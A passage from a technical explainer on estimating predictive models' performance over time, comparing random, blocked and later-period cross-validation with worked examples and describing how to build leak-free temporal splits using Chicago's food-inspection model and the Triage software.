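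Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that uncorrelated errors are not enough. A shock on 10 March changes that day's value, which affects the values for 11 March and later. Those later values are in the training set, so the fitted weights depend on the shock, and the middle term is generally not zero. The bias can differ between candidate models, so it could change their ranking. Lusompa argues purely from theory and does not estimate the size of the bias, though he notes that it disappears as the series grows. *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes the general point that bias is often negligible, and that accepting a little more of it can greatly reduce the variance of an estimate. Lusompa's objection therefore matters most when the series is short and when the models perform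 similarly.

The result also assumes a stationary process and does not cover a model like Chicago's, which uses burglaries and tobacco licences. Random folds also leave gaps in a series, which cause trouble for the many forecasting methods that work through it in order, as *Forecasting* (2020) points out.

### Blocked and grouped folds

The usual way to prevent this leak is to keep related records together. In blocked cross-validation, the analyst cuts the series into ten consecutive blocks, without shuffling, and uses each block once as the test set. Only the days at the edges of a test block then have close neighbours in the training data. Hv-blocked cross-validation also drops a few observations on each side of the test block from the training data.

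Dropping the neighbours of test days works much better with blocks than with random folds. With 1,000 days in ten blocks, dropping 30 days on each side of the test block removes at most 60 of the 900 training days. With random folds, the 100 test days are scattered through the series, and dropping even five days on each side of each one leaves only about 310 training days. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, warn that a model may underfit when so few training days remain.

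In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical problem with ordinary cross-validation on stationary series, but they still recommended blocked cross-validation. Cerqueira and his co-authors describe a study of large collections of tweets in date order, in which random folds estimated performance significantly less accurately than blocked ones. The best blocked scheme was about as accurate as the best test on later data.

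For repeated records of the same person, the equivalent is grouped folds, which keep all of a person's records in the same fold. This measures performance on people who are not in the training data, which may not be the right target. Chicago's model mostly scores restaurants that inspectors have visited before, so keeping all of a restaurant's records in one fold could underestimate how well the model would perform in use.

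Neither remedy puts the data in date order, so a model still trains on records from after its test block. It is then tested on a gap between periods it has already seen, and if the process is drifting, that is usually easier than predicting the next period.

### Random folds under drift

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, measured how much this matters. He simulated series of 10,000 values in which each value depended on up to five previous ones, while one feature of the process drifted. He fitted each model to the first 80% of a series and recorded its actual error on the last 20%. He then used eight validation schemes to estimate that error from the first 80% alone. He repeated this 1,000 times for each kind of drift.

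The error measure was the share of variance left unexplained, or $1-R^2$. The table gives the typical miss (the root mean squared difference between estimated and actual error) in percentage points for linear regression under five of the schemes. Both rolling schemes add training data at each step, but one tests on all the remaining data and the other only on the next block.

| What changes during the series | Random folds | Blocked folds | Last 10% | Rolling, all later data | Rolling, next block |
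|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Average level jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Weights on past values shrink by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Weights rise and fall in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Weights jump at random | 13.4 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11.2 |

Random folds gave the best estimates when the process was stable, but the rolling tests were only slightly worse. Random folds were also nearly the best when the weights moved in cycles, since the past then contains examples of what will come next. They were by far the worst when the average level jumped, though using blocks removed most of the disadvantage. Blocks helped much less when the weights moved and did not return. In the shrinking case, the series became harder to predict over time, so every scheme was too optimistic. Random folds understated the unexplained variance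 by 3.2 points on average, and the better rolling scheme understated it by 1.5.

Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model that uses one past value. Leaving out a term for how the drift curves within the training period, it is

$$R^2\approx\varphi_v^2-(\varphi_v-\varphi_t)^2-\frac{1-\varphi_t^2}{n}$$

where $\varphi_t$ is the true weight in the middle of the training period, $\varphi_v$ is the weight at the time of the test, and $n$ is the number of training observations. The second term is the cost of drift and the third is the cost of limited data. If the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45, drift costs 0.0025, and limited data cost the same when $n$ is 300. Cross-validation trains on more observations and so reduces the third term, while a rolling test keeps the training data closer to the test data and usually reduces the second.

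The simulations fit this account. When the weights shrank by 10%, cross-validation, especially in blocks, gave better estimates for series with fewer than about 2,000 observations, and tests on later data gave better estimates for longer series. With 10,000 observations, random folds and rolling tests performed similarly until the weights shrank by about 6%. Rolling tests were best from there to about 18%, and a single test on the last 10% of the data was best beyond that. When the task was to predict only whether the series would rise or fall, the 6% threshold was instead about 15%.

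He also tried the schemes on S&P 500 shares, using models that predicted which would beat the day's median return. For random forests, the estimated error rate was typically off by about 1.0 percentage point with random folds and 0.5 with the better rolling scheme. That is a large difference in a field where accuracy is usually around 54%.

Cerqueira and his co-authors compared eleven ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real time series, mostly hourly or daily. They made the estimates from the first 70% of each series and checked them against the model's error on the last 30%. The most accurate method on average tested the model on the period after a randomly chosen date, and repeated this for ten dates. Random folds tended to understate the error, and they were among the worst methods on the 31 series that a statistical test classed as non-stationary.

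On the 31 stationary series, random folds ranked first, as the theory would suggest. When the team extended the comparison to 174 series, random folds were among the worst methods on both the 97 stationary series, where blocked folds were best, and the other 77, where the repeated later-period test was best.

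## The case for testing on a later period

People who prefer a later-period test want validation that "emulates the way in which our models will be used", as Ghani and Schierholz recommend. Chicago's health department, for example, knows the results of past inspections and has to rank restaurants for inspections that haven't happened yet. Testing its model the same way means fitting it to what the city knew on some past date and scoring it on the inspections that followed.

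Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, separates two questions about software that detects network attacks: whether it can tell attacks from ordinary traffic, and whether it will work next month. Researchers can answer only the first with a random held-out test, because the training data include records from after the test cases.

### Advertising and consumption

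Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) made a similar argument in economics. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, they asked whether changes in advertising affect how much Americans spend, or the other way round. They counted advertising as a cause of consumption if past advertising improved a forecast that already used past consumption. They had 80 quarters of data, from 1956 to 1975, and built their models on the first 60, keeping the last 20 for comparing forecasts.

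The table shows how much the squared error changed when the second series was added to a model that used only past values of the series being predicted.

| Forecast | Change in error, 1956–70 (used for fitting) | Change in error, 1971–75 (held back) |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, adding past advertising | 13% lower | 11% higher |
| Advertising, adding past consumption | 4% lower | 17% lower |

In-sample fit suggested that advertising influenced consumption more than consumption influenced advertising, but results for the later quarters suggested the opposite. After refining the models, the three economists found no significant evidence that advertising affects consumption and some evidence that consumption affects advertising.

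Ashley and colleagues had chosen the form of each model by trying many versions on the first 60 quarters, so they distrusted the fit to those quarters. They thought it "both safer and more natural" to put considerable weight on later data. Inoue and Kilian's defence of full-sample tests allows for such searching if the analyst sets a stricter threshold for significance. The analyst has to know how many models were considered to set that threshold, but not to test a model on data that played no part in choosing it. Ashley and colleagues had used their judgement at several steps, so nobody could have counted the alternatives.

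Their evidence is limited, though, because 20 quarters is a short test. They also conceded that their approach was vulnerable to structural change and that they didn't know where best to divide the data.

### Out-of-time samples in lending

Lenders call a later-period test out-of-time validation. Experian's *Understanding Validation Samples Within Model Development* (2018), a guide from a company that builds credit models, contrasts it with an in-time sample, typically a random 30% of the accounts. The guide recommends a recent period for the out-of-time sample because conditions then may be closer to those in which the lender will use the model. The lender can also use the result as a baseline for monitoring the model.

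*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires banks that rate borrowers with statistical models to document a validation process with "out-of-time and out-of-sample performance tests". They must also state any circumstances in which a model does not work effectively. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions the two tests only as examples of what a bank may do, and the guidance is not enforceable.

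A bank could test its model on later loans to the same firms, which can guard against changes over time, or on different firms in the same years, which can guard against changes in which firms are in the sample. Stein's *Benchmarking default prediction models* sets out a way to validate models that is robust to both kinds of change. Next year's lending will usually bring both later dates and new firms. These rules and guides record what supervisors and lenders consider prudent, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of how well each test predicts a model's performance in use.

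### Where the gap comes from

Write $E_{\text{in}}$ for a model's in-sample error, $E_P$ for its error on new cases from the same process, and $E_Q$ for its error in use. The gap between the first and the last has two parts:

$$E_Q-E_{\text{in}}=\underbrace{(E_P-E_{\text{in}})}_{\text{optimism}}+\underbrace{(E_Q-E_P)}_{\text{change}}$$

AIC, the bootstrap and cross-validation account for optimism but not for change over time. An analyst who uses a cross-validated error to forecast deployed performance therefore assumes that such change will have no effect. Testing on a later period measures the combined effect of optimism and change. However, the test captures change between the training and test periods, while the analyst wants to know about change between the training period and the period of use. The test is a good guide only to the extent that these two changes are alike.

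A larger data set reduces optimism but not the effect of change over time, so an analyst with more data gains less from a method that corrects only for optimism. Optimism was negligible for Chicago's model, so any large shortfall in its performance in use would have to come from change.

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, built a formal test on this comparison. They define the surprise loss as the loss on a later case minus the model's average in-sample loss. A forecast breakdown has occurred if the average surprise loss is significantly above zero. Take a correctly specified linear regression with $k$ weights and $m$ training cases, and suppose that two things change between training and testing. The noise variance rises from $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\Delta$, and the true weight on one input shifts by $\delta$. If that input has mean zero and variance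 $v$ and is unrelated to the others, the expected surprise loss under squared loss is about

$$\Delta+v\,\delta^2+\frac{2\sigma^2k}{m}$$

(The 2005 paper has a factor of one half on the middle term, but expanding the square gives the version here.) The last term is the optimism formula for ordinary regressions. Giacomini and Rossi show that adding an AIC-type penalty to the in-sample loss removes this term but leaves the other two.

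The first two terms require different responses. If a weight has shifted, the analyst should refit or rebuild the model. If only the noise has grown, the predictions are less accurate but the weights are still right, and a new model would do no better. The average surprise loss doesn't show which has happened, so a poor result on a later period isn't enough to show that the model needs replacing.

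A change in the inputs alone does not always cause a breakdown. Giacomini and Rossi simulated series in which the weight on unemployment never changed, using actual US unemployment data as the input. A standard test for changes in the weights wrongly found a change every time, because unemployment had behaved differently in different periods. Giacomini and Rossi's own test correctly found the model reliable. In *Understanding Models' Forecasting Performance* (2010), Rossi and Sekhposyan separated forecasting performance into instability, predictive content and overfitting, and used the method to study why economic models forecast exchange rates so poorly.

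### A weight that falls every year

A small example shows how much the estimates can differ. Each outcome equals a weight times one input, plus noise with variance 1. The input has mean zero and variance 4. The true weight is 1.0 in year 1 and falls by 0.1 each year, reaching 0.5 in year 6. The analyst has the same large number of cases from each of years 1 to 5 and will use the model in year 6.

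A model with weight $b$ has an expected squared error of $1+4(b-w)^2$ in a year when the true weight is $w$. Fitting to all five years gives $b=0.8$, the average weight. This equals the true weight in year 3 and is off by 0.1 or 0.2 in the other years, which adds an average of 0.08 to the expected squared error.

| Method | Estimated squared error |
|---|---|
| In-sample fit, years 1 to 5 | 1.08 |
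| Random cross-validation, years 1 to 5 | 1.08 |
| Fit to years 1 to 4, test on year 5 | 1.25 |
| Actual error in year 6 of the model fitted to years 1 to 5 | 1.36 |

Cross-validation agrees with the in-sample figure because the samples are large enough that the in-sample figure has almost no optimism, and because every fold contains the same mix of years. Collecting more cases from the same five years would not change either figure. The later-period test gives 1.25 because a model fitted to years 1 to 4 has a weight of 0.85, whereas the weight in year 5 is 0.6.

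The later-period estimate is still 0.11 too low because the tested model was less out of date than the final one will be. The tested model's four years of training data are centred two and a half years before year 5, while the final model's five years are centred three years before year 6. If the analyst instead fitted the final model to years 2 to 5, its weight would be 0.75 and its error in year 6 would be 1.25, equal to the later-period estimate.

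The analyst should still refit the model before using it. A blog post, *Train, validate and test partitions for out-of-time performance take planning and thought*, recommends choosing a model's structure by testing and then refitting it to all the labelled data, so that the final fit includes the newest records. Here, the model fitted to years 1 to 4 would have an error of 1.49 in year 6, compared with 1.36 after refitting.

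R-squared exaggerates the decline in the model's quality. It is 0.70 in-sample, 0.49 in the later-period test and 0.32 in year 6. But even a model with the right weight would reach only 0.50 in year 6, because by then the input explains less of the outcome. Part of the fall from 0.70 was therefore unavoidable, and squared error better measures how much the outdated weight worsens the predictions.

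### Choosing how much history to use

When the relation being modeled changes over time, the analyst may want to discard old records. In-sample criteria can't guide that choice because they can't compare models fitted to different records. The likelihood in AIC and BIC covers all the training records, so its size depends on how many there are. Averaging it per record doesn't solve the problem, since a model can fit a small training set well and predict other records badly.

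The falling weight shows this. Suppose the analyst is deciding whether to fit a model to all available years, only the latest, or only the first. The random test scores each model on held-out cases from all five years. The later-period test applies the same three options to years 1 to 4 and scores the resulting models on year 5.

| Training data | In-sample error | Random test | Later-period test | Actual error in year 6 |
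|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years so far | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Latest year only | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| First year only | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The model fitted to the latest year has the same in-sample error as the model fitted to the first, though one has nearly twice the error of the other in year 6. The random test also fails to distinguish them, and it favours the model fitted to the full history because a weight of 0.8 is the best compromise across the five years. Only the later-period test ranks the three models correctly. Choosing the model it ranks first would cut the error in year 6 from 1.36 to 1.04, so the test can improve the model as well as the estimate of its performance.

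The advantage of recent data depends on having enough of it. With 20 weights to estimate and only 100 cases a year, the model fitted to the latest year would lose about two-thirds of its lead over the model fitted to all five, even if the other 19 weights never changed. The later-period test score would reflect that loss, since the test scores each model after fitting it to the smaller sample.

In-sample criteria also don't suit boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Like random forests, boosted trees have no simple count of weights, and they can reduce their in-sample error almost to zero. This is a reason to test on held-out data, but a random sample addresses the problem as well as a later period does.

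### Measuring what the decision needs

Most organisations can act on only some of the cases they score. If staff can handle $k$ cases, the natural measure is precision at capacity, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring cases in which the predicted event happens:

$$\text{precision at }k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For the agency that can inspect 5% of sites, $k$ is 5% of the list. AIC, which scores the probabilities for every site, is no substitute.

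A random held-out test can measure precision at capacity, but it usually ranks cases from different dates together. Suppose that 20% of restaurants have a violation in any summer month and 10% in any winter month, and that a model scores restaurants by month alone. In a pooled test set, the top 5% are all summer cases, so the precision is 20%, a third higher than the 15% from choosing at random. In July, though, every restaurant gets the same score, so the model can't help the city choose among them. Ranking the cases as of a single decision date, as the city would, reveals this.

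The test set also needs a realistic share of positive cases. Le illustrates the point with intrusion detection, where attacks are a tiny fraction of events. If an alarm goes off for 99% of attacks and 1% of ordinary events, 99% of its alarms are real when half the test cases are attacks, but only about 9% are real when one event in a thousand is an attack. Analysts often add copies of rare cases, or drop common ones, to make training easier. Ghani and Schierholz advise doing that only to the training data. Scoring every case from a later period keeps the proportions that staff would have met.

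Some mistakes also do much more harm than others. In an emergency department that predicts cardiac arrest over the next six hours, a false alarm may take a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a missed case may mean a death. Le recommends deciding how serious each kind of mistake is before choosing the data, since this determines both the performance measure and the score at which staff should act.

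Precision measured on a later period is noisy when it rests on few cases. If an agency visits 50 homes a model flagged and finds hazards in 20, the model's precision is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. One later period of that size can't distinguish a model with a true precision of 40% from one with 45%, which is a reason to repeat the test at several dates.

### When the later-period test doesn't help

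If nothing changes, the second part of the gap is zero, and testing on a later period only makes the error estimate noisier. When the outcome noise has variance 1 and the model is good, the average squared error on $n$ test cases has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.045 for a single year of 1,000 cases and 0.02 for cross-validation over five such years. In Schnaubelt's stable simulations, a single test on the last 10% of the series was also less accurate than random folds. Inoue and Kilian found that holding back data also reduces the power to detect real effects.

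Noise can also hide change. With only 100 test cases in year 5 of the falling-weight example, the estimate of 1.25 would have a standard error of about 0.18, and the analyst could easily miss the difference from 1.08. With 10,000 cases, the standard error would be under 0.02. More data make a later-period test less noisy but don't correct cross-validation for drift. With a large data set, a later-period test therefore has little downside and can reveal change. The case for skipping it is strongest when data are scarce and the analyst has good reason to think the process is stable.

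An analyst who isn't sure can run both tests. Cross-validation within years 1 to 4 gives an error of 1.05, and the test on year 5 gives 1.25. This difference is large relative to the noise, which is evidence that something changed between the training years and the test year.

It is not evidence about what happens next, because the analyst in the example will have the same estimates, 1.08 from cross-validation and 1.25 from the later-period test, whatever the weight is in year 6.

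| Weight in year 6 | Actual error of the model fitted to years 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (returns to its average) | 1.00 |
| 0.6 (stops falling) | 1.16 |
| 0.5 (keeps falling) | 1.36 |
| 0 (the relation disappears) | 3.56 |

If the weight returns to 0.8, cross-validation gives the better estimate. If the fall stops, one estimate is too high and the other too low by about the same amount. If the relation disappears, neither estimate is useful, and the model does far worse than predicting zero every time, which would have an error of 1.00.

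Giacomini and Rossi suggest looking for warning signs by testing whether past surprise losses were related to anything known at the time, such as the state of the economy. They found some evidence of a breakdown in US inflation forecasts based on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, and linked it to volatile inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set monetary policy. The method can warn only of breaks that resemble earlier ones. For other breaks, the Federal Reserve guidance relies on monitoring a model after deployment, as products, clients and market conditions change. Monitoring can detect a break only after the predictions have begun to go wrong.

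## How to build a temporal split, date by date

A prediction, its outcome and the database entry recording that outcome can be dated months apart. An analyst who confuses these dates may train the model on outcomes from the test period, so sorting the records by date and splitting the list in two doesn't guarantee a fair test on later data.

The construction has nine steps:

1. Fix the decision date.
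2. List the cases eligible on that date.
3. Compute each input only from records that existed by then.
4. Set the outcome window.
5. Keep only the training dates whose outcome windows close before the test decision date.
6. Move the last training date further back if outcomes take time to reach the database.
7. Choose how far back the training dates go.
8. Refit the model as often in the test as in practice.
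9. After testing, refit on all the data before use.

Researchers at the University of Chicago built Triage, open-source software that automates most of these steps. Its tutorial, DSSG's *Triage*, comes from the Data Science for Social Good programme and uses Chicago's food inspections as its example. The model predicts whether a facility will fail an inspection in the following year. The baseline settings are:

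| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Records available for inputs | 1 January 2014 to 31 December 2017 |
| Records available for outcomes | 2 January 2014 to 31 December 2017 |
| Outcome window | 1 year |
| Refitting interval | 1 year |
| Time between training dates | 1 month |
| Longest span of training dates | 1 year |
| Length of the test period | 0 days (one list, made on the day of refitting) |

### The decision date, the cohort and the inputs

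In Triage, a decision date means midnight at the start of that day. DSSG's *Cohort and Label Deep Dive* explains that an input may use a record only if it was available before then. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which of the day's patients will develop diabetes, using measurements from the appointment itself. DSSG sets the decision date to the day after the appointment so that the model can use them. This matches real use only if staff can enter the measurements and get a prediction during the visit. If the clinic's system updates overnight, the decision date has to be the day of the appointment, and the model can't use that day's measurements.

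The next step is to list the temporal cohort, which in the tutorial means every facility active on the decision date. One sample facility, a McDonald's, was active until 9 November 2017. It belongs in the cohort for 1 January 2017, because the city could have inspected it then, but not in the cohort for 1 January 2018. An analyst who started with a 2018 list of open restaurants would wrongly leave it out of the 2017 test.

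The analyst then recomputes the inputs for each decision date. On 1 January 2016, the number of inspections in the previous six months was 2 for a Food 4 Less, 4 for the McDonald's and 6 for a Jewel grocery store. These counts might differ a month later, so each facility has one row per date.

Inputs also need enough history. With the baseline settings, a count of all past inspections covers one month of records on 1 February 2014 but two years on 1 January 2016, so a count of 2 means different things on the two dates. A second version of the tutorial's settings starts the input records in 2010 and leaves the outcome records unchanged, which makes the counts much more comparable.

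### The outcome window

The outcome window starts on the decision date. In the tutorial, it runs up to, but not including, the same date a year later, and a facility's outcome is 1 if it fails any inspection in that time. For the decision date of 1 January 2014, the outcome is 1 for the Jewel store, which failed in February, and for the McDonald's, which failed in April and September. It is 0 for the Food 4 Less, which had three inspections that year and failed none.

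If nobody inspected a facility during the window, its outcome is unknown. DSSG advises leaving it missing, since counting it as a pass would train the model to rate the places inspectors neglect as safe. In other problems, a missing record indicates the outcome. Someone with no jail booking in the window was presumably not booked, and a student with no enrolment record has presumably dropped out. According to DSSG's *Experiment Algorithm Deep Dive*, Triage keeps every eligible case in the test set whether or not it has an outcome. Some facilities at the top of the list may therefore have no result, and the analyst has to decide how to count them in precision at capacity.

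An outcome is also unknown while its window is still open. By the end of 2017, a facility scored on 1 July 2017 has been observed for only six months, so it may still fail even if it has not failed yet. *Temporal Graph Learning for Forecasting Invoice-Network Liquidity Exposure* (Madugula, Esteva de la Rosa and Shankar, 2026) forecasts the invoices that firms will issue over the next 30, 60 or 90 days. It codes a firm with no invoices in the window as zero if the window is complete and as missing if it is not.

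On any date, a firm has already received some invoices that will fall due within 30 days. Madugula and colleagues used these as inputs and counted only newly issued invoices in the outcome. Counting the existing invoices too would have made the forecasts look better than they were, because the model would have been "predicting" bills already in the ledger.

### Which training dates the test date allows

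Let $t$ be the test decision date, $w$ the length of the outcome window and $r$ the time that an outcome takes to reach the database. A training date $s$ is allowed only if

$$s+w+r\le t$$

The tutorial uses a one-year outcome window and has no reporting delay. For the test date of 1 January 2017, the latest allowed training date is therefore 1 January 2016, because its outcome window closes on 31 December 2016.

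The rest follows from the date-splitting code, which Code Climate's *src/triage/component/timechop/timechop.py* reproduces. The code steps back a month at a time from the last training date through the permitted one-year span, including both ends. For the 2017 test, that gives 13 dates, the first of every month from 1 January 2015 to 1 January 2016.

For the test on 1 January 2016, the last training date is 1 January 2015, and a full year before that is 1 January 2014. The outcome records start on 2 January 2014, so the code drops 1 January 2014, which leaves 12 training dates.

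| Test date | Training dates | Rows per facility | Last training window closes | Test outcome window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2017 | 1 January 2015 to 1 January 2016 | 13 | 31 December 2016 | 2017 |
| 1 January 2016 | 1 February 2014 to 1 January 2015 | 12 | 31 December 2015 | 2016 |

Moving the start of the outcome records by one day, to 1 January 2014, would give the earlier block 13 training dates too. The code would also add a third block, with a test on 1 January 2015 and only one training date.

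The 13 rows hold much less information than rows from 13 separate facilities would. Neighbouring windows share eleven months, so one failed inspection in December 2015 gives 12 of the 13 rows an outcome of 1.

### What one wrong date does

Suppose the analyst adds training rows for 1 July 2016, six months before the test date. These rows use information from after the test date, because their outcome window runs to 30 June 2017. If a restaurant fails an inspection on 15 March 2017, that failure sets its outcome to 1 in both the training row and the test row, although nobody could have known about it on 1 January 2017.

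Suppose every restaurant has the same 40% chance of failing at least once in a year, and failures come at random times. No model can then identify restaurants with a higher risk, but a flexible model could still recognise each restaurant from its address and repeat its outcome from the July row.

Under these assumptions, the chance of a failure in any half-year is 22.5%. Of the restaurants with a training outcome of 1, about 56% (22.5/40) failed in the first half of 2017, which both windows cover, so their test outcome is certain to be 1. The other 44% have a 22.5% chance of failing in the second half of 2017. As a result, 66% of the restaurants the model flags have a test outcome of 1, compared with 23% of the rest. In real use both groups would fail at the same rate of 40%, so the test makes the model appear excellent at finding risky restaurants when it is not.

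Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, produced the same kind of illusion with simulated financial returns that were pure noise. The outcome at each step was the sum of the next 20 returns. The model's inputs were four moving averages of past returns, and it predicted each outcome by copying the outcome of the training case with the most similar inputs. Li excluded training cases within a certain number of steps before or after each test case, then measured the correlation between predictions and outcomes, whose true value is zero.

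| Steps excluded on each side | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With 10 steps excluded, the closest training window still shared 9 of its 20 steps with the test window. The false skill almost vanished anyway, because the most similar training window was often further away in time than the closest one. A model that can identify individual restaurants can easily find the closest window, so an analyst shouldn't count on a partial gap being enough.

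Forecasting software does not always leave a gap between the training and test dates. In a forecast $h$ periods ahead, the last $h-1$ training rows have outcomes that nobody could have observed on the first test date. The application in *4Cast Lab* (2026) removes these rows only if the user turns that setting on. One splitting function in the Python library fklearn sets the gap to zero days by default. Triage subtracts the outcome window automatically. It can also chart the training and test dates with a command given in DSSG's *Temporal Validation Deep Dive*, and a wrong date is much easier to spot in the chart than in a settings file.

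### Purging, embargo and reporting delay

Purging removes training cases whose outcome windows overlap those of the test cases. Marcos López de Prado developed it for financial cross-validation, where the training data lie on both sides of the test block. An embargo removes additional training cases just after the test block, because markets may still be reacting to events in the test period after the windows stop overlapping. A test that trains only on the past needs purging but not an embargo, because it has no training cases after the test block.

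Li regards the two as the same move, which is to put distance between the test cases and the training data. For a loss no larger than $M$, Li proves that training on later data can bias the expected loss on a test case by at most

$$2M\,\beta(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the distance from the test case to the nearest later training case, and $\beta(\delta)$ measures how strongly events that far apart still depend on each other. The bound depends on how close the later data are and not on how much of it there is. In the noise simulation, five shuffled folds gave an apparent correlation of 0.32, whereas five consecutive blocks, which used just as much later data, gave 0.004.

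However, leaving a gap around the test block does nothing about drift, because the model still trains on data from after the block, as it does with blocked folds. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) cuts its sample into equal intervals, tests on each in turn and drops five days of data on either side. It acknowledges as a drawback that some of the tests fall before the training data.

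A gap can also be too long. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) has a longest forecast horizon of 20 trading days but uses a gap of 140, on the principle that the gap must exceed the whole span of data that one training outcome can touch. It leaves one such gap before a validation block of 126 days and another after it, so the newest training case is more than 400 trading days old, or over a year and a half, when the test starts. This makes the test cases more nearly independent of the training cases. But if users would refit on newer data, and if the market drifts, the test will understate how well the model would perform in use.

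An analyst who trains only on the past should use the real gap, $w+r$. Triage's code accounts for $w$ but has no setting for $r$. If inspection reports take up to a month to reach Chicago's database, then on 1 January 2017 the city doesn't yet have all the results from December 2016. The last usable training date becomes 1 December 2015, and the analyst has to drop the 1 January 2016 rows by hand, leaving 12 rows per facility. Delay does the most harm when a missing record counts as a negative outcome. For example, someone booked into jail in late December would appear in the training data as not booked if the record hadn't arrived yet.

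If the analyst sets aside another block of data between training and test, the same rule applies at each boundary. Madugula and colleagues reserved the six months before each test year to calibrate their prediction intervals. They required every training window to close before that block began on 1 July, and every calibration window before the test year began on 1 January.

### How far back to train and how often to refit

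With a sliding window of one year, the 2017 test in the tutorial uses 13 training dates. If the analyst raises the maximum training span to ten years, the window expands to include all available records, and the same test uses 24 training dates, from 1 February 2014 to 1 January 2016. The earlier test still uses 12, because there are no older records to add.

Expanding windows therefore give later tests more training data. In one example in the University of Chicago's *timechop* (2017), the package page for Triage's date-splitting component, the tests of July 2014, 2015 and 2016 have one, three and five training dates, respectively. Part of any improvement in the scores over those years could come from the extra data. The analyst can compare the two kinds of window on an earlier decision date, such as 1 January 2016, and choose between them without using the 2017 test.

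An analyst should refit the model in the test as often as the organisation will refit it in use. If the city refits once a year but the analyst refits every month in the test, the tested models will, on average, have been fitted much more recently than the one in use. Madugula and colleagues refitted their models once a year but updated the inputs every month, a common arrangement because recomputing inputs is usually easier than approving a new model. Changing the tutorial's refitting interval to six months would produce four test dates instead of two, but an analyst shouldn't shorten the interval just to get more test dates.

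### Setting the length of the test period

The outcome window, which is how far ahead each prediction extends, is easy to confuse with the test period, which is how long a fitted model makes new predictions before the next refit. The organisation's calendar should determine both lengths.

Ghani and Schierholz suggest asking how far ahead the predictions must reach, how often the model will be updated and how often new data arrive. If a school chooses at the start of the year which students will get help all year, its predictions must cover the whole year. If a model is updated daily, the test can move forward a day at a time. For early warning systems, DSSG recommends making the test period as long as the interval between refits. For inspections, the length of the test period depends on how far ahead the agency schedules its visits.

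| What the city does | Length of test period | Test dates |
|---|---|---|
| Refits each January and makes one list for the year | 0 days | 1 January |
| Refits each January and makes a new list every month | 1 year | The first of each month, January to December |
| Refits and makes a new list every month | 0 days, with monthly refitting | The first of each month |

In the second case, the model is eleven months old when it produces the December list, and the test should show whether its quality has fallen by then. A test period of 0 days would measure the model only when it was new.

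The longer the test period, the earlier the last refitting date in the test must be. It can be no later than the end of the outcome records minus the outcome window and the test period. With outcomes recorded up to the end of 2017 and a one-year outcome window, that date is 1 January 2017 if the test period is 0 days and 1 January 2016 if it is a year. With the one-year test period, the settings allow only that one refitting date, so the city would have twelve monthly lists, all from the same model.

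The outcome windows of those twelve lists overlap, just as the training windows do, so the lists would not be twelve separate tests. Bad luck in one month would affect nearly all of them. *4Cast Lab* points out that forecasts several periods ahead also have correlated errors, even when the forecasts are as good as possible. An analyst who treats the twelve scores as independent will therefore be far too confident in their average.

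### Refitting before use

The last step is to refit the chosen recipe. The command in DSSG's *Retrain and Predict* takes a recipe and a prediction date, trains a new model on all the data up to that date and scores the current cases. The rule about outcome windows still applies, and according to a code comment on Code Climate, the training date is the prediction date minus the training outcome window. With a one-year window, the latest training date for a list on 1 January 2018 is 1 January 2017, so the training data now include the cases that had been the test set.

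### Leaks that survive a correct split

Even when every date is right, information about the test period can still reach the model through the preparation of the data.

#### Processing the whole dataset at once

Analysts often fill in missing values with an average, rescale the inputs or pick the most useful ones before they split the data. DSSG warns that filling gaps with a column's mean leaks information if the mean includes later values. Triage uses the mean of the cases on the same decision date, and Madugula and colleagues used medians from the training rows only. Choosing inputs is usually the riskiest of these steps because it uses the outcomes. If an analyst keeps the 20 inputs most correlated with failure in data from 2014 to 2017, some of them will be chosen because of chance patterns in the 2017 data.

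The best check is to delete every record dated after the test decision date and rerun the whole preparation. The inputs, filled-in values, scaling factors and list of chosen inputs should be identical. Madugula and colleagues automated this check for their inputs. To check the choice of inputs, the analyst can also shuffle the outcomes and repeat the whole procedure, including that choice. Any predictive skill that remains must come from a leak or chance.

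#### Records entered late or revised

An inspector may visit a restaurant on 29 December and file the report on 5 January. If the analyst filters by the date of the visit, the model gets a record that the city did not have on 1 January. Deleting later records won't reveal the problem if the deletion also goes by the date of the visit. DSSG's *Using triage for a Project* therefore calls for the date on which each piece of information became known.

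Revisions are harder to detect. If a restaurant successfully appeals in March and a clerk changes December's failure to a pass, the database no longer shows that the inspection was still recorded as a failure in January. Triage's tutorial assumes that events never change once they are in the database, so the software does not protect against this. The analyst can check for revisions by comparing the current database with a backup from the time. If no backups exist, the analyst can start saving a copy every month and count how many old records change. These copies also show how long outcomes take to arrive, and so how large $r$ should be.

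#### Rows chosen by what happened afterwards

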